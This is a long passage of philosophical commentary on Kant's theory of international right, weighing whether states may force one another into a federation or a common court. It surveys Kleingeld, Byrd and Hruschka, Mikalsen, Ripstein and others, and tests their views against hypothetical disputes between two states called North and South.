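A second difficulty is that Kant thinks every right includes an authority to compel. If South has a duty of right to enter a common constitution but nobody may compel it, North's claim seems defective in the way Kant associates with the state of nature. Kleingeld can reply that we should expect this between states that are still in the state of nature. But Anna was allowed to use force even though she and Bruno were also in the state of nature.

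### Gentz's objection

Friedrich Gentz, who attacked the league in an essay of 1800, knew Kant's philosophy well. *The Alternative to Perpetual Peace* (2015) calls him one of Kant's most influential students. According to Tochigi's summary in *フリードリッヒ・ゲンツ「永遠平和について」* (2013), a Japanese translation of the essay, Gentz considers and rejects a universal state, Fichte's plan for a state closed to foreign trade, and two kinds of federation. He prefers the balance of power, which was then going out of favour.

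He argues against the league that a free treaty lasts only until one party has the will and the power to break it, so it adds nothing to the existing peace. Later critics add that only peaceable states will join a voluntary league, and that a member that becomes warlike will leave, as happened to the League of Nations in the 1930s. They also argue that strong states will use the league when it suits them and ignore it otherwise.

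Kleingeld concedes that Kant never explained in detail how the league would work, that Gentz was right to complain about this, and that Kant did not think a league could guarantee peace. But she argues that it would still make a difference, because the congress Kant describes in 1797 offers arbitration and does not just collect promises.

Suppose a patrol from North shoots a shepherd from South in the mountain pass. Without a league, the two governments must agree that they want a mediator and then agree on one, while their generals tell them not to wait. A league would give them a procedure to follow and ambassadors who already know each other. Kant expects third states to offer mediation even without a league, because wars hurt them too (8:368). Kleingeld takes this to show that mediation is useful, which is a reason to make it permanent.

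Gentz's argument works only if the will to fight is fixed before governments talk to each other. This is sometimes true, since an arbitrator will not change the mind of a ruler who has decided on conquest, and the League of Nations met several such rulers. But governments also drift into wars they did not plan, and a treaty that includes a procedure for settling disputes can influence them. Kleingeld notes that the League of Nations was an imperfect test of Kant's plan, since its members kept their standing armies. She also says that a fair assessment has to include the wars that mediation prevented, postponed or shortened, as well as the visible failures. She does not try to count these wars, which would be hard because a war that did not happen leaves little evidence of what prevented it. Her reply makes it plausible that a league helps, but how much it helps remains an empirical question.

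In Kleingeld's account, postponing the world federation matters because Kant thinks states can use the time to reform. A state that does not have to arm can spend money on schools and work on its own constitution. It may become a republic, whose citizens hesitate to go to war because they have to approve wars and pay for them. Fewer wars then leave more room for reform. In his drafts for the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant adds that secure external freedom makes people readier to govern themselves morally, which in turn strengthens their obedience to law (23:354–355). People who may have accepted peace because war was expensive come to think that peace is right. When peoples agree sufficiently about the principles of right, they can voluntarily set up a common authority.

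Kleingeld acknowledges that the weak point is the claim that republics are peaceful. The political scientist Michael Doyle found in two centuries of wars that democracies do not start wars against other democracies. But they are as ready to fight other kinds of states as those states are to fight each other. Citizens of a powerful country may expect a war against a weak one to demand little of them, and the representatives who vote for it often come from a different class from the soldiers. Governments can also mislead voters. Kleingeld concedes that the evidence is compatible with a group of democracies that keep peace among themselves while jointly subjugating or exploiting everyone else. Trade also promotes peace less reliably than Kant believed, since states compete for markets and raw materials, and arms manufacturers employ people in democracies too.

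This weakens one part of her reply to Gentz more than the other. A standing procedure for mediation is useful whether or not republics are peaceful. But if republics are peaceful only towards each other, adding republics to the league does not necessarily bring the remaining states closer to wanting a federation.

### Why peaceful republics would still need a common judge

Kleingeld finds several reasons in Kant for wanting a federation even if his optimism proves justified and every state becomes a republic that never attacks anyone. If states are peaceful only because peace benefits them, they may stop being peaceful when it no longer does. Human beings are free and have a tendency to evil, so they always threaten each other's freedom to some degree, and public laws have to contain the threat. Finally, Kant says that even good-natured and law-abiding people need a state (6:312), and Kleingeld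 thinks the same is true of peoples.

The last reason answers the question, since the first two only cast doubt on the assumption that the republics will stay peaceful. North and South could both be model republics with no wish to fight and still need a judge for the pass, just as Anna and Bruno, though honest, needed one for their tree.

In 1796 the future Romantic critic Friedrich Schlegel argued that an ideal state would contain no coercion, because states need force only when people break the law. By the same reasoning, an ideal world would be a republic of republics that freely obeyed common laws. Kleingeld suggests that Kant may have been answering Schlegel in 1797 when he wrote that the necessity of public coercion does not depend on any fact of experience.

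Rawls is her main modern opponent on this point. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he uses the original position, a thought experiment in which representatives choose principles of justice without knowing facts that would let them favour their own side. One group chooses principles for a single society, then a second group, representing whole peoples, chooses principles for relations between them. The second group chooses a confederation of free and independent peoples and rejects world government, which Rawls says would be despotic. He claims to be following Kant's lead. The confederation has no means of enforcement, but Rawls does not regard this as a problem because he thinks its members will have no reason to fight each other.

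Kleingeld answers that Kant's warnings about despotism concern a universal monarchy, so Rawls cannot use them against a federation. Rawls is also supposed to be describing an ideal in which everyone complies with the principles and conditions are favourable, so it is strange to assume that a world government would oppress people. Kleingeld notes that Rawls treats his two groups differently without explaining why. The first group willingly accepts a common legal system with the power to enforce its laws. The second counts independence among a people's fundamental interests, when one would have expected an interest in common laws instead.

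The dispute over the pass is also a problem for Rawls's confederation. If the confederation arbitrates between North and South and makes the loser comply, it has taken away an important part of their independence and begun to resemble a federation. If it cannot make the loser comply, there is no way to settle a dispute between two well-meaning peoples who both think they are right. Rawls could reply that such peoples would live with an unresolved quarrel, and they probably would. But on Kant's view, peace would then depend on their restraint, and neither would have a secure right to the pass.

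Kleingeld does defend Rawls against other critics, including Charles Beitz, Thomas Pogge and Andrew Kuper, who think he should have used a single original position for everyone on earth. She argues that Kuper, who regards states mainly as sources of oppression, starvation and war, compares the ideal world of persons with the worst of actual states. In a just democracy, citizens make their laws together and care about being able to do so, and a theory of justice should respect the interest this gives them in their own state. So the second stage has a justification, though Rawls hardly supplied it. But this interest does not commit citizens to unlimited independence. If Bruno can keep his freedom in a republic whose laws he helps to make, perhaps South can keep its freedom in a federation whose laws it helps to make. Caranti, who ties sovereignty to a state's full control over its military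 force, would disagree.

### Four countries

Kleingeld's ban on coercion covers very different kinds of regime. In a 2014 exchange with Kleingeld, the philosopher Alyssa Bernstein considers four countries: a republic willing to join, a non-democracy that consults its people, a mild despotism, and a brutal regime.

The republic poses no difficulty because it joins voluntarily. The second country is harder because, if its rulers consult the people and then refuse, nobody can be sure whether the people have refused. But an invader would know no better, and would be substituting its own judgment for the people's.

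The mild despotism is a further difficulty for Kleingeld's argument. She says that individuals in the state of nature may be forced into a state because they have no political autonomy to violate. But the despot's subjects have no political autonomy in practice either, since they live under laws they do not make. She has to mean that a people already united under law is entitled to decide on its constitution, even while its ruler prevents it from doing so. This fits Kant's belief that despotisms can reform themselves. If South may one day become a republic by its own efforts, an outsider who settles its constitution now takes that decision away from it.

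The brutal regime may not even have laws. It would then be a barbarism in Kant's sense. His draft lets states resist forced entry because they already contain public law, and that reason would not apply here. The people there seem to be in Bruno's position and would gain from almost any legal order.

Bernstein objects that paternalism is the wrong ground for the ban, and there is good reason to agree. A paternalist coerces people for their own good, but Anna takes Bruno to court because her own land is not secure without one, not to improve his life. Likewise, North wants a judge for the pass and has no opinion about how South should live. The forced marriage analogy is a good answer to Cloots, who wanted to liberate people, but not to a neighbour with a boundary dispute. Political autonomy is a better ground, since a forced constitution overrides it whatever the motive. But North's citizens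 also govern themselves, and South's refusal leaves them with only provisional rights. Byrd and Hruschka conclude from such considerations that states may compel each other after all.

Kleingeld replied in the same year that the ban has no exceptions. Kant's wording favours her, since he exempts states with any legal constitution, just or not. Even when he allows the victors over an unjust enemy to make its people change their constitution (§60), he does not add that the victors may enrol the country in a federation.

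There is also a practical argument for making no exceptions to the rule that states must join voluntarily. If states could force only brutal regimes to join, each strong state would decide for itself which regimes were brutal, and Cloots shows how broadly it might apply the term. But the rule is hard on people who live under such a regime. They have to wait until they can free themselves, because on this reading their misery gives other states no right to bring them into a federation.

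### When the time has come

Kleingeld says the move to the second stage should wait until all states have become republics and their citizens are enlightened enough to want the enforceable laws of a republican federation. She admits that Kant does not explain how anyone would know that this point had arrived. In his lectures on anthropology he once expected the process to take "thousands of years" (25:696–697), so he may not have found the question urgent.

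By 2001 Habermas had given up hope for a world federation, because he thought that successful political integration needs a collective identity, which humanity as a whole can never have. Kleingeld leaves that question open, since nobody knows how far a cosmopolitan outlook will spread. But she thinks that bodies such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization should gain further powers only through fully democratic processes. Her argument is consistent with a few willing republics federating first while the other states stay in the league, which fits Kant's own description of the state of nations as something that grows.

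In her review of Kleingeld's *Kant and Cosmopolitanism*, Shell asks whether a world federation would need everyone's consent or whether the elected representatives of all nations could agree on their people's behalf. She says the book does not explore the question. If every person has to agree, there will never be a federation, but letting representatives decide brings back the problem of South's outvoted minority. Consent through representatives is still easier to defend, since citizens of any republic live with laws they opposed. But those laws come from a legislature they already share, whereas the representatives' vote would replace the final authority itself.

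Democratic consent can at least show when a federation may begin, but a refusal does not show whether a people is unready or merely avoiding its duty. A republic that fears for its constitution would cast the same vote as one that simply wants to act as it likes in the pass. South's parliament could vote every ten years that the time has not yet come, and on Kleingeld's reading North may argue, offer better terms or take the dispute to the congress, but it may not use force.

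## Byrd and Hruschka: states may compel one another to accept a common court

In a 2008 article, *From the State of Nature to the Juridical State of States*, Byrd and Hruschka argue that Kant came to give states the same right against each other that Anna has against Bruno. They agree with Kleingeld that he wanted a state of nations in the end and meant the league as a stage on the way. But they think any state may force any other to join a state of nations, by war if nothing milder works, so North would not have to wait for South's parliament.

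### One constitution for all nation states

Byrd and Hruschka call the goal a "juridical state of nation states". The first "state" means a condition, and a juridical condition is the opposite of the state of nature. In it, public laws fix what rights people can have, a market lets them exchange what they own, and a court issues binding rulings on their disputes.

Byrd and Hruschka's 2010 commentary, *Kant's Doctrine of Right*, extends this model from one country to the world. All nation states would live under a single republican constitution, with legislative, executive and judicial powers that come from the united will of those it governs. North and South would remain states, as they would not under a universal monarchy. Following §61, Byrd and Hruschka concede that states can never fully achieve this condition, only keep approaching it.

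Byrd and Hruschka put trade under a separate body of law, Kant's cosmopolitan law. They think it covers only commerce between whole peoples, though many readers take it for a charter of world citizenship, and they describe it as "the idea of a perfect World Trade Organization". It would have its own public laws and a trade court whose decisions were final, and it could exist before states had a common court for their other disputes. South might then obey a tariff ruling while still refusing to let anyone judge its claim to the mountain pass.

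Byrd and Hruschka's account of freedom also suggests an answer to the worry that South would lose its independence. A person's external freedom has a negative side, independence from other people's choices. They argue that it also has a positive side, dependence on common laws, though they admit that Kant never says this explicitly. If this holds for states, South now has only the negative side of its freedom, and even that is insecure because North could invade at any time.

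### What Kant left out in 1797

The obstacle to this reading is Kant's 1795 remark that states have "outgrown" coercion by others to bring them under a wider constitution. Byrd and Hruschka treat it as a view he abandoned. They hold that scholars get perplexing results by mixing arguments from *Theory and Practice*, *Toward Perpetual Peace* and the *Doctrine of Right*, because the three works differ widely and Kant could change his mind. They take the *Doctrine of Right* as his final statement, and the remark does not appear there.

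Byrd and Hruschka also think Kant had good reason to drop it. South's constitution regulates what its citizens may do to one another and to their government, but not what South may do to North, so it is no substitute for a common law between the two states.

According to Mikalsen's *In Defense of Kant's League of States* (2010), Byrd and Hruschka support the change of mind with a parallel between states and persons. Kant calls a state a moral person. They infer that it can acquire rights like those of individuals, so that territory corresponds to property and a treaty to a contract. If South can own a pass, it owns it provisionally until there is a common authority, as Anna owned her field. Kant allows someone with a provisional claim to force anyone who disputes it to join her under a civil constitution (6:256). Replacing "person" with "state" in this argument yields the right to compel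 South.

Kant encourages this kind of inference in the preface to the *Doctrine of Right*, where he says that the later sections can easily be inferred from the earlier ones (6:209), and Byrd and Hruschka accept this. But he says it to explain why he worked out the later sections less thoroughly, and he adds that public right is under so much discussion that a decisive judgment can wait. So it is not obvious that his chapters on the state and on international right give his final view. His silence about "outgrown" states may reflect a change of mind, or he may have left the point out.

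### The evidence for a right to compel

Byrd and Hruschka also cite the opening of §55, where Kant mentions free states' original right to make war on each other in the state of nature. He adds in a parenthesis that the aim is "perhaps" to bring about something closer to a rightful condition. A war with that aim would be fought to found something like a common legal order.

Mikalsen, a philosopher who defends the league as Kant's final ideal, objects that Byrd and Hruschka ignore the context. §55 is about whether a state may use its own subjects to fight, and Kant answers that it may only if they consent to each war through their representatives. He mentions the purpose of war only in passing, to introduce that question. Mikalsen finds no better support in §§56–58, which cover what states may do while the lawless condition lasts, not whether they may force each other out of it. He is right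 about §55, because a parenthetical remark qualified by "perhaps" is hardly enough to establish a right to wage war on peaceful neighbours.

§53 is much harder for him. There Kant divides the rights of states into a right to go to war, a right during war, and a right after war, which is the right to constrain each other to leave the condition of war and form a constitution that establishes lasting peace (6:343). The verb for "constrain", *nötigen*, is the one he uses at 6:256 for what an owner may do to a neighbour who disputes her property.

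The definition of an unjust enemy in §60 could also support Byrd and Hruschka's view, and more strongly than the passages Mikalsen discusses. Suppose that South's parliament resolves never to accept any judge over its borders. If every state resolved this, no two states could ever leave the state of nature, so South seems to fit the definition, and Kant sets no limit to how far other states may go against an unjust enemy. However, his own example is a state that breaks public treaties, and South has only declined to sign one.

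### The evidence against it

Readers who reject the coercive reading often rely on 8:385, where Kant says that a federative condition for avoiding war is the only rightful condition compatible with the freedom of states. Byrd and Hruschka can answer that he wrote this in 1795. But by their own rule of interpretation, the dispute must then be settled by the *Doctrine of Right*, where several passages count against them.

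Mikalsen takes §61, where Kant contrasts his dissolvable congress with the American union, to show that Kant rejected even a limited federal world state. Under §54, a state may renounce the league to keep out of a war among the other members, and Mikalsen argues that this right of neutrality protects citizens. If the league could order a state to fight in such a war, it would be using that state's citizens for purposes that are not their own. §59 also supports this reading, since Kant lists neutrality among the rights of peace and allows states to ally for their common defence but not for attack.

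The book's conclusion is the most damaging passage. Kant writes there that practical reason pronounces an irresistible veto, "There is to be no war", and that no one should pursue his rights by war (6:354). He then says that people must work towards the best constitution by gradual reform. They may not violently overthrow an existing defective constitution in one leap, because in the interval there would be no rightful condition at all (6:355).

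Byrd and Hruschka might reply that the veto sets the condition states must eventually reach, and that §56 permits war in the meantime. That is true, but the grounds for war that Kant lists in §56 are injuries and threats, and he does not include the refusal to accept a common court.

§53 can be read consistently with the rest of the text if the right to constrain states to leave the condition of war is a right *after* war. If South attacks North and loses, North may insist, as part of the peace, on arrangements that make another war less likely, but it may not start a war to get them. Bernstein likewise argues that Kant permits defence against an aggressor but not a war to found a federation. This reading leaves §55's parenthesis unexplained, and it is hard to reconcile with Kant's 1795 note that a neighbour harms me merely by living beside me without a common law. Still, it accounts for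 more of the 1797 text than a general right to conquer states that refuse to join.

### Older and newer arguments from strict analogy

The idea of a world authority with power over unwilling states predates Kant's commentators. Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher of the generation before Kant, described a *civitas maxima*, or greatest commonwealth, in his book on the law of nations (1749). It makes positive law and can coerce nations, though Wolff admits that its ruler is a fiction. Capps and Rivers, in *Kant's Concept of International Law* (2011), think Kant probably had Wolff in mind when he argued against a state of nations in 1795, though they can offer very little direct evidence.

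Cloots proposed a universal republic of individual persons that would have absorbed every existing state. Byrd and Hruschka keep the nation states because they treat each as a moral person with rights of its own. This protects South from annexation, but it raises a question that Cloots did not have to face, which is whether a moral person made up of citizens under law is really in the same position as Bruno was.

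Carson, who would have the great powers compel the rest, wrote in 1988 on the assumption that a full-scale nuclear war was likely before long. According to Mikalsen, he would prefer even a global tyranny to Kant's voluntary federation. That preference is understandable if the alternative is the destruction of most of humanity, but it is far from Kant's view. Kant thought that even the state of war was better than one power ruling all the others (8:367), and he denied that the good a ruler does can justify coercing anyone. As its title indicates, though, Carson's essay argues for what Kant *should* have said.

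Pallikkathayil, who bases the duty to leave the state of nature on rights over one's own body, stays closer to Kant's principles. She argues that his objections do not apply to a federal world state whose members remain sovereign in their internal affairs, and that even founding such a state by force is consistent with right. Because her argument starts from rights over the body, it also supports a common judge for disputes that are not about land. Whether North's patrol wronged the shepherd it shot in the pass depends on whether he reasonably seemed to threaten it. Neither government has the standing to decide that for both, and this would be true even if they had agreed on the whole border.

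Her federation also takes much less from South than Cloots's republic would. South keeps control of its legislature, schools and taxes. It loses only the power to judge its own disputes with North, and on Kant's view of the state of nature it never had a conclusive right to that power.

### One hold-out and three strong neighbours

Suppose North has formed a federation of this kind with two other large states, East and West. They have a court for disputes between members and a common force to carry out its verdicts. Together they have six times as many soldiers as South, a small republic that refuses to join. South's parliament objects that the judges would come from three countries whose merchants all want the pass open. The three governments reply that South is leaving everybody's borders unsettled and give it a year to change its mind.

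Byrd and Hruschka would say that South is doing wrong and that its three neighbours may compel it to accept their court. To be a court, it must bind all the parties. If the three could ignore verdicts in South's favour, they would be like the hired guards who restrain everyone except themselves. But for now the three decide among themselves whether their court is impartial enough for South to have no excuse for refusing it.

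Mikalsen objects that the stronger side would be setting the terms of cooperation alone, whereas right requires restrictions that come from everybody. Taken by itself, this objection would also rule out coercion that Kant allows between individuals. Anna may have been stronger than Bruno too, and Kant still lets her force him into a civil condition whose first laws will probably favour her.

His other argument does find a difference. The right to compel a state is in the last resort a right to wage war on it, and a war puts the existing legal orders on both sides at risk. If the coalition shells South's capital, South's courts may close and its land registry may burn. South's citizens would then lose the conclusive rights they had against one another for the sake of a better relation to North, whereas Anna and Bruno had no public law between them to lose. Mikalsen concludes that, since people's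 first duty of right is to create and keep a state, there can be no right to put one at risk. He quotes Ingeborg Maus, a German political theorist, who likens such compulsion to a revolution that fails and ends in a state of nature.

This is a better reason for sparing South than the charge of paternalism, because it also applies to a neighbour who cares only about the pass. It applies in the coalition's own countries too, because their citizens would bear part of the risk. But it depends on how dangerous the war is. If South would give in after a day's fighting, its courts might stay open throughout, and the objection would need a basis other than danger.

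The argument is also weaker against milder pressure. Mikalsen grants that states have means of coercion other than war but holds that a right to compel must ultimately include war. This does not obviously follow, since a creditor may force a debtor to pay but may not burn down the debtor's house with other tenants inside. One could allow the coalition some means of pressure without allowing it to wage war.

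Some of those means need no special permission. Kant's cosmopolitan law lets peoples offer to trade with one another but obliges nobody to accept, so the three states would wrong nobody by closing their own markets to South until it joins. But a blockade that stopped South from trading with anyone else would interfere with dealings to which they are not a party, and to justify it they would need the right that Byrd and Hruschka claim for them.

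South's parliament can ask the coalition a harder question, which is whether the soldiers of North, East and West would make North leave the pass if the court awarded it to South. The three are strong enough to compel South, and that same strength makes it doubtful that anyone could compel them. They could reduce this doubt before they threatened anybody. North could take a dispute with East to the court, lose, and withdraw. After several such cases, South's fear of a biased court would look more like a pretext. Carson's coalition of nuclear powers could not give even this assurance unless its members had first submitted to a judge among themselves. They would then already have solved the most dangerous part of the problem without coercing any small state.

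Pallikkathayil's federation faces the same difficulty in a different form. It promises to leave its members sovereign at home, but it has just forced South to join. If the coalition later decided that South's customs law affected its neighbours and therefore fell under the federation's authority, South would have to plead its case before the federation's court. Citizens of any federal country run this risk, but usually not under judges whom a victorious army installed.

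A despotic state that refused to join would have a weaker objection to being compelled than the republic has. Byrd and Hruschka distinguish a juridical condition from a despotic regime that only calls itself a state, and they think Kant's ban on revolution protects only a juridical condition. If they are right, war against a despotic regime puts less at risk, because its subjects have few secure rights to lose. But the coalition would again decide which regimes count as despotic.

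### A body that anyone may leave

Bernstein also objects that forcing South to join Kant's congress would be self-defeating, because members may leave it. If the coalition made South attend the first meeting, South could withdraw at the second.

Even a forced first meeting could do some good. South would have to hear the case about the pass and then walk out in front of everyone, which may be worse for it than never having come. But the meeting would put South under no lasting obligation, and the coalition would have to begin again every time South left. Coercion makes sense only if South cannot leave, and then the body is no longer the congress of §61 but something much more like the American union that Kant contrasts with it.

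Byrd and Hruschka can avoid this difficulty by saying that the right to compel belongs to the ideal, the juridical state of nation states, and that the congress only approximates it. On this reading, however, Kant says very little about the institution that one state may force another to join. In §61 he holds that only a universal union of states could make their rights conclusive and bring true perpetual peace, but adds that nobody could govern a union that stretched too far. It would be strange if states had a right to go to war to establish a union that he thinks would be ungovernable, but not to establish the congress he recommends.

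A voluntary body can still use force. Kant names his dissolvable league after the ancient Greek amphictyony, a league of twelve neighbouring peoples around a shrine, each with an equal vote. Capps and Rivers quote the Athenian orator Aeschines on the oath, in which members swore not to destroy one another's cities or cut off their running water, and to march together against any member that did. The oath as Aeschines gives it contains no promise to make anyone join. Historians doubt that the amphictyony ever amounted to an international organisation, and Kant does not discuss the oath.

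### Which premise has to go

Kant says that every right comes with an authority to compel, and that states, like persons, have a duty of right to leave the state of nature. He also says that a public right of nations can be realised only through a congress that its members can dissolve. It is hard to hold all three claims without weakening one of them.

Byrd and Hruschka keep both states' authority to compel one another and the analogy between states and persons, so they have to treat the congress as a stopgap, although Kant ends his chapter on international right with it. They also have to deny that South's existing legal order gives it any immunity from compulsion, and to accept that in practice the strongest states will judge when a neighbour has refused for long enough to be compelled. Pallikkathayil accepts similar drawbacks, though her federation requires less of its members.

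Kleingeld keeps the duty and the final goal of enforceable law, but holds that others may not compel a people until it agrees. She therefore has to say that a people's right to govern itself outweighs North's claim to a judge for as long as that people withholds its agreement.

Mikalsen instead gives up part of the likeness between persons and states. He thinks the problems that make a coercive authority necessary between persons arise only partly between states, so a voluntary league can be enough for them. Capps and Rivers reach a similar result by relying more on republican government. They argue that as states become republics, law between them can exist without a world state to enforce it. Both positions avoid the invasion of South and the charge that Kant recommends a makeshift. But their defenders need to explain why two honest republics can live rightfully with an unenforced verdict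 about the pass when two honest farmers could not do so with one about a tree.

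## Ripstein: why states need a court but no world government

In a few pages near the end of chapter 7 of *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) argues that honest republics need only a court to have secure rights against each other, whereas honest individuals also need a legislature and a police force. On his reading, Kant proposed a league because he rejected a world state on principle, not because rulers were stubborn or the earth was too large. The principle is that states differ from persons in ways that remove most of the reasons persons have for needing a common government.

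Ripstein's argument depends on his claim that the defects of the state of nature are "internal to the concepts of acquired rights". Anna needed a legislature and an executive because she claimed a field, which was not part of her. Someone who had acquired nothing would need neither, so Ripstein asks whether states acquire anything in relation to each other.

### Territory as a body

Byrd and Hruschka think they do, since they treat a state's territory as its property. Ripstein denies it. In a phrase that Mikalsen quotes, he calls territory "just the spatial manifestation of the state". South's territory is the area in which its laws hold. South did not exist before it had territory, and without territory it would not be a state. A person's relation to her body is similar, since she never acquired it and cannot leave it behind. A soldier from North who crosses the border therefore interferes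 with South itself, just as the stranger who snatches an apple from someone's hand interferes with that person.

Kant says something close to this in the second preliminary article of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, which forbids rulers to acquire states by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift (8:344). He writes that a state is a society of human beings whom nobody but the society itself may command. It has its own roots, like the trunk of a tree, and to graft it onto another state is to turn a moral person into a thing. In the *Doctrine of Right* he adds that the sovereign owns no land, because he might then get into a dispute over it with a subject, and there would be no judge to settle it (6:324). But Kant also says in the article on acquiring states that a state, unlike the ground it stands on, is not a possession. This is awkward for Ripstein, because the ground would then be something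 a state or its people has, rather than its body.

If territory is like a body, states do not face the problem of assurance that Anna and Bruno faced. Anna need not stay off Bruno's field until he gives her a guarantee, but she may never hit him. Likewise, North must keep out of South even without a guarantee. Ripstein observes that when Kant discusses conflicts between states, he never says that a state may take another's land until it has a guarantee. Mikalsen uses this to argue against Byrd and Hruschka. Kant lets an owner force her neighbour into a civil condition because it must be possible to own things, and if states own nothing in relation to each other, this reason for compelling them does not apply.

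§61 of the *Doctrine of Right* is the hardest passage to reconcile with the analogy between a state's territory and a person's body. Kant calls what states gain or keep by war provisional, a word he never uses of anyone's right to his own body. A defender of Ripstein can fairly answer that conquered provinces and contested borders are exactly the cases in which it is uncertain where one state ends and the next begins. But the defender then concedes that the analogy is strongest for the capital and weakest at the border, since North and South both claim the pass but nobody else claims Anna's left arm.

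### A public body with no private ends

On Ripstein's view, states, unlike persons, do not want things for themselves. Bruno may want more land to keep more cattle, and he may pursue it as long as he takes nobody else's. South's government holds its powers only to maintain and improve a legal order for its citizens, so it has no purposes of its own to pursue at a neighbour's expense. It may fight only to defend that legal order. Mikalsen says that the concept of a genuine state rules out aggressive war, because war puts the whole public order at risk and only the state's survival could justify that risk. A president who invades a neighbour for its silver is therefore using a public office for a private end, even if his parliament voted for the invasion.

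*Ripstein and International Right* (2010), a blog post on the chapter, points out that Kant never states this argument explicitly. It also notes that if true republics never attack anyone, the second definitive article of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, which requires a federation of free states, more or less reduces to the first, which requires every state to be a republic.

The second article survives only as a way of settling honest disagreement. Suppose a river rises in South and flows into North. South builds a dam to water its fields, and in a dry summer North's mills stop and its cattle die. No soldier has crossed the border, and nobody in South wishes North any harm. South says it has used its own water on its own territory. North says the dam is as much an attack as poisoning its wells would be, and wants to send engineers to breach it. Whether that would be defence or aggression depends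 on whether the dam was a wrong, and each government is judging its own case. A court can decide the question in the name of both without taking over their armies. For Ripstein, this is why the congress Kant describes in 1797 resembles a court and has no parliament or police force beside it.

The dam example also gives a reason to doubt that states can do without a parliament. Reason does not determine how much of a river the upstream country may keep, just as it did not determine whether clearing or grazing gave Anna and Bruno their land. A court with no statute to apply would have to choose a figure, and would then be making law for two peoples who never elected it. States can avoid this by agreeing on a rule beforehand and asking the court only to apply it, but this solution depends heavily on what kind of right an agreement between states creates.

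### A verdict that nobody enforces

Critics of the league ask what good a verdict does if the loser can ignore it. Mikalsen answers that a state that ignores a verdict does wrong, but that the wrong is now avoidable. Before there was a court, even the most scrupulous state could only act on its own judgment or give way to its neighbour's, so one state's will decided the dispute either way. Once there is a court, a state that wants to settle its dispute rightfully can do so. This is an improvement, but a court without police would give Anna and Bruno the same opportunity. Kant does not think that would be enough for them, so Mikalsen's answer works only if states have no belongings that need a guarantee.

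The body analogy does help here. If the court awards the pass to South and North's garrison stays, the garrison is on South's territory, so South is only defending itself when its army drives the garrison out. Because the verdict has settled which side is the defender, South needs no permission from a world police force. Anna, by contrast, may look like an aggressor to everyone else if she goes to take back a plough that Bruno has carried off.

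But South has to be strong enough. If North has twice as many soldiers, it will probably keep the pass, and force will have decided the dispute, which is what Ripstein himself says is wrong with war. He can reply that North is now plainly in the wrong, and that other states can see this and may help South defend itself. This gives South some protection, but a court alone cannot do for South what an executive did for Anna, whose field stayed hers however strong Bruno was.

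### Two republics and a supply agreement

Pallikkathayil raises a different difficulty. Even if states do not own their territories, they contract with one another, and a contract gives each party a right it did not have before. States therefore still have acquired rights against one another, and someone needs to secure those rights.

Suppose that North and South are both republics and have no quarrel about their border. North is short of grain, so it signs a ten-year agreement to pay South 2 million thalers every spring for 10,000 tons every autumn. A clause excuses South after an exceptional harvest failure. In the fourth year a drought halves the harvest, and South delivers 4,000 tons and keeps the rest for its own people. North objects that South has also refilled its reserve stores, and that the clause was meant for famines. The two governments dispute 6,000 tons, worth 1.2 million thalers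 at the agreed price, and each sincerely believes that it has kept to the agreement.

Ripstein's court can rule on the clause. Suppose it decides that the drought excuses half of the shortfall, so that South still owes 3,000 tons or a refund of 600,000 thalers. South's parliament, with an election coming, votes not to pay. If states may use force only in defence, North may not go to war over the money, since South has neither invaded nor threatened it. Kant's §56, on the right to go to war, seems to allow more than this, but Mikalsen reads it as a permission for defensive war. In the fifth year, North can still deduct 600,000 thalers from its next payment. In the tenth there is no next payment, so North has good reason not to pay in advance that spring, and South has equally good reason not to deliver first. Each would have to perform with no guarantee that the other will, as Anna would have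 had to.

In *Political Independence, Territorial Integrity and Private Law Analogies* (2019), Ripstein argues that states stand side by side, as private persons do, without being private themselves. He distinguishes territory from property and treaties from contracts. One reason for the second distinction is that states are public. In Kant's account, a contract gives one person a right to another's future act, which puts part of the other's choice at her disposal (6:273–274). A private person may commit her choices in this way for any purpose. A government has its powers only for the sake of its citizens, and it cannot sign those powers away for profit. A treaty would then be a public commitment by two authorities to act in a certain way, rather than a trade between two owners.

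In the grain case, the distinction answers part of the objection. North has not bought a share of South's harvest, and South could not have given up its duty to feed its own people. So North cannot complain, as a merchant might, that South should have delivered in full and let its citizens go short. But the court still found that South owes 600,000 thalers. If North has a right to that money, then on Kant's principle that every right carries an authority to compel, Pallikkathayil can ask who is to compel South to pay. If North has no such right, treaties are much weaker than Kant thought, since his example of an unjust enemy is a state that breaks them. The distinction limits what a treaty can oblige a state to do, but it does not remove the problem of assurance, at least where one side has to perform first.

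National courts could supply the missing enforcement without a world police force, though. If South's state grain company has a bank account in North, North's courts can seize it. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in member countries enforce arbitration awards made abroad, and companies have used it to collect from foreign governments, although immunity protects most public property. If South agreed beforehand to such seizures, North's court would be carrying out a verdict that both republics had authorised. Otherwise it would be judging and enforcing in its own country's case.

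### Whether a confederation is already law

Capps and Rivers go further than Ripstein. They read him as holding that Kant's argument for the law of nations is incomplete, because it covers only the need to make states' entitlements conclusive and leaves out the legislature and the executive. They reply that Kant left these out because he thought them unnecessary, and add that Ripstein later argues for this himself. On their account, international law can only take the form of a loose confederation without coercive power, and it takes that form as states become republics. In their words, "if we get state-building right, the law of nations follows".

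Such a confederation can do without officials of its own because its members already have them. Capps and Rivers cite the French jurist Georges Scelle, who argued that national officials play a double role, carrying out international law as well as the law of their own country. A judge in North who seizes the grain company's account is carrying out international law. So would a judge in South who told her own government that it had to pay. This second possibility sets republics apart, because a despot can dismiss a judge who rules against him, while South's parliament would have to defy its own courts as well as the congress to avoid paying.

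The classic objection to law of this kind comes from the *Federalist Papers*, which Capps and Rivers also cite. In the fifteenth paper (1787), Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a stronger union of the American states, argued that a law without a penalty is only advice. He did not object to leagues between independent nations, but he thought they depended entirely on good faith, and he recalled that European powers had spent the early part of the century making alliances and promptly breaking them. Capps and Rivers can reply that few of those powers were republics. They agree with the Kant scholar Paul Guyer that the rulers of a republic cannot act from self-interest alone and must have some respect for morality. Hamilton's main example is harder for them to answer. The American states had elected legislatures and courts of their own, and they still failed to pay the money that Congress required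 of them under a constitution they had all accepted.

Mikalsen defends a similar league, though he keeps its tasks closer to those of an arbitrator. He finds further support for it in Kant's division of public right into the law within a state, the law between states, and a cosmopolitan law for dealings between states and foreigners (6:311). The last two presuppose several states. He grants that this does not refute Kleingeld or others who want a limited federation, because states would survive in that too. He also denies that a theory that gives states so much protection must care more about states than about people. States matter in it because individuals cannot be independent of one another without them.

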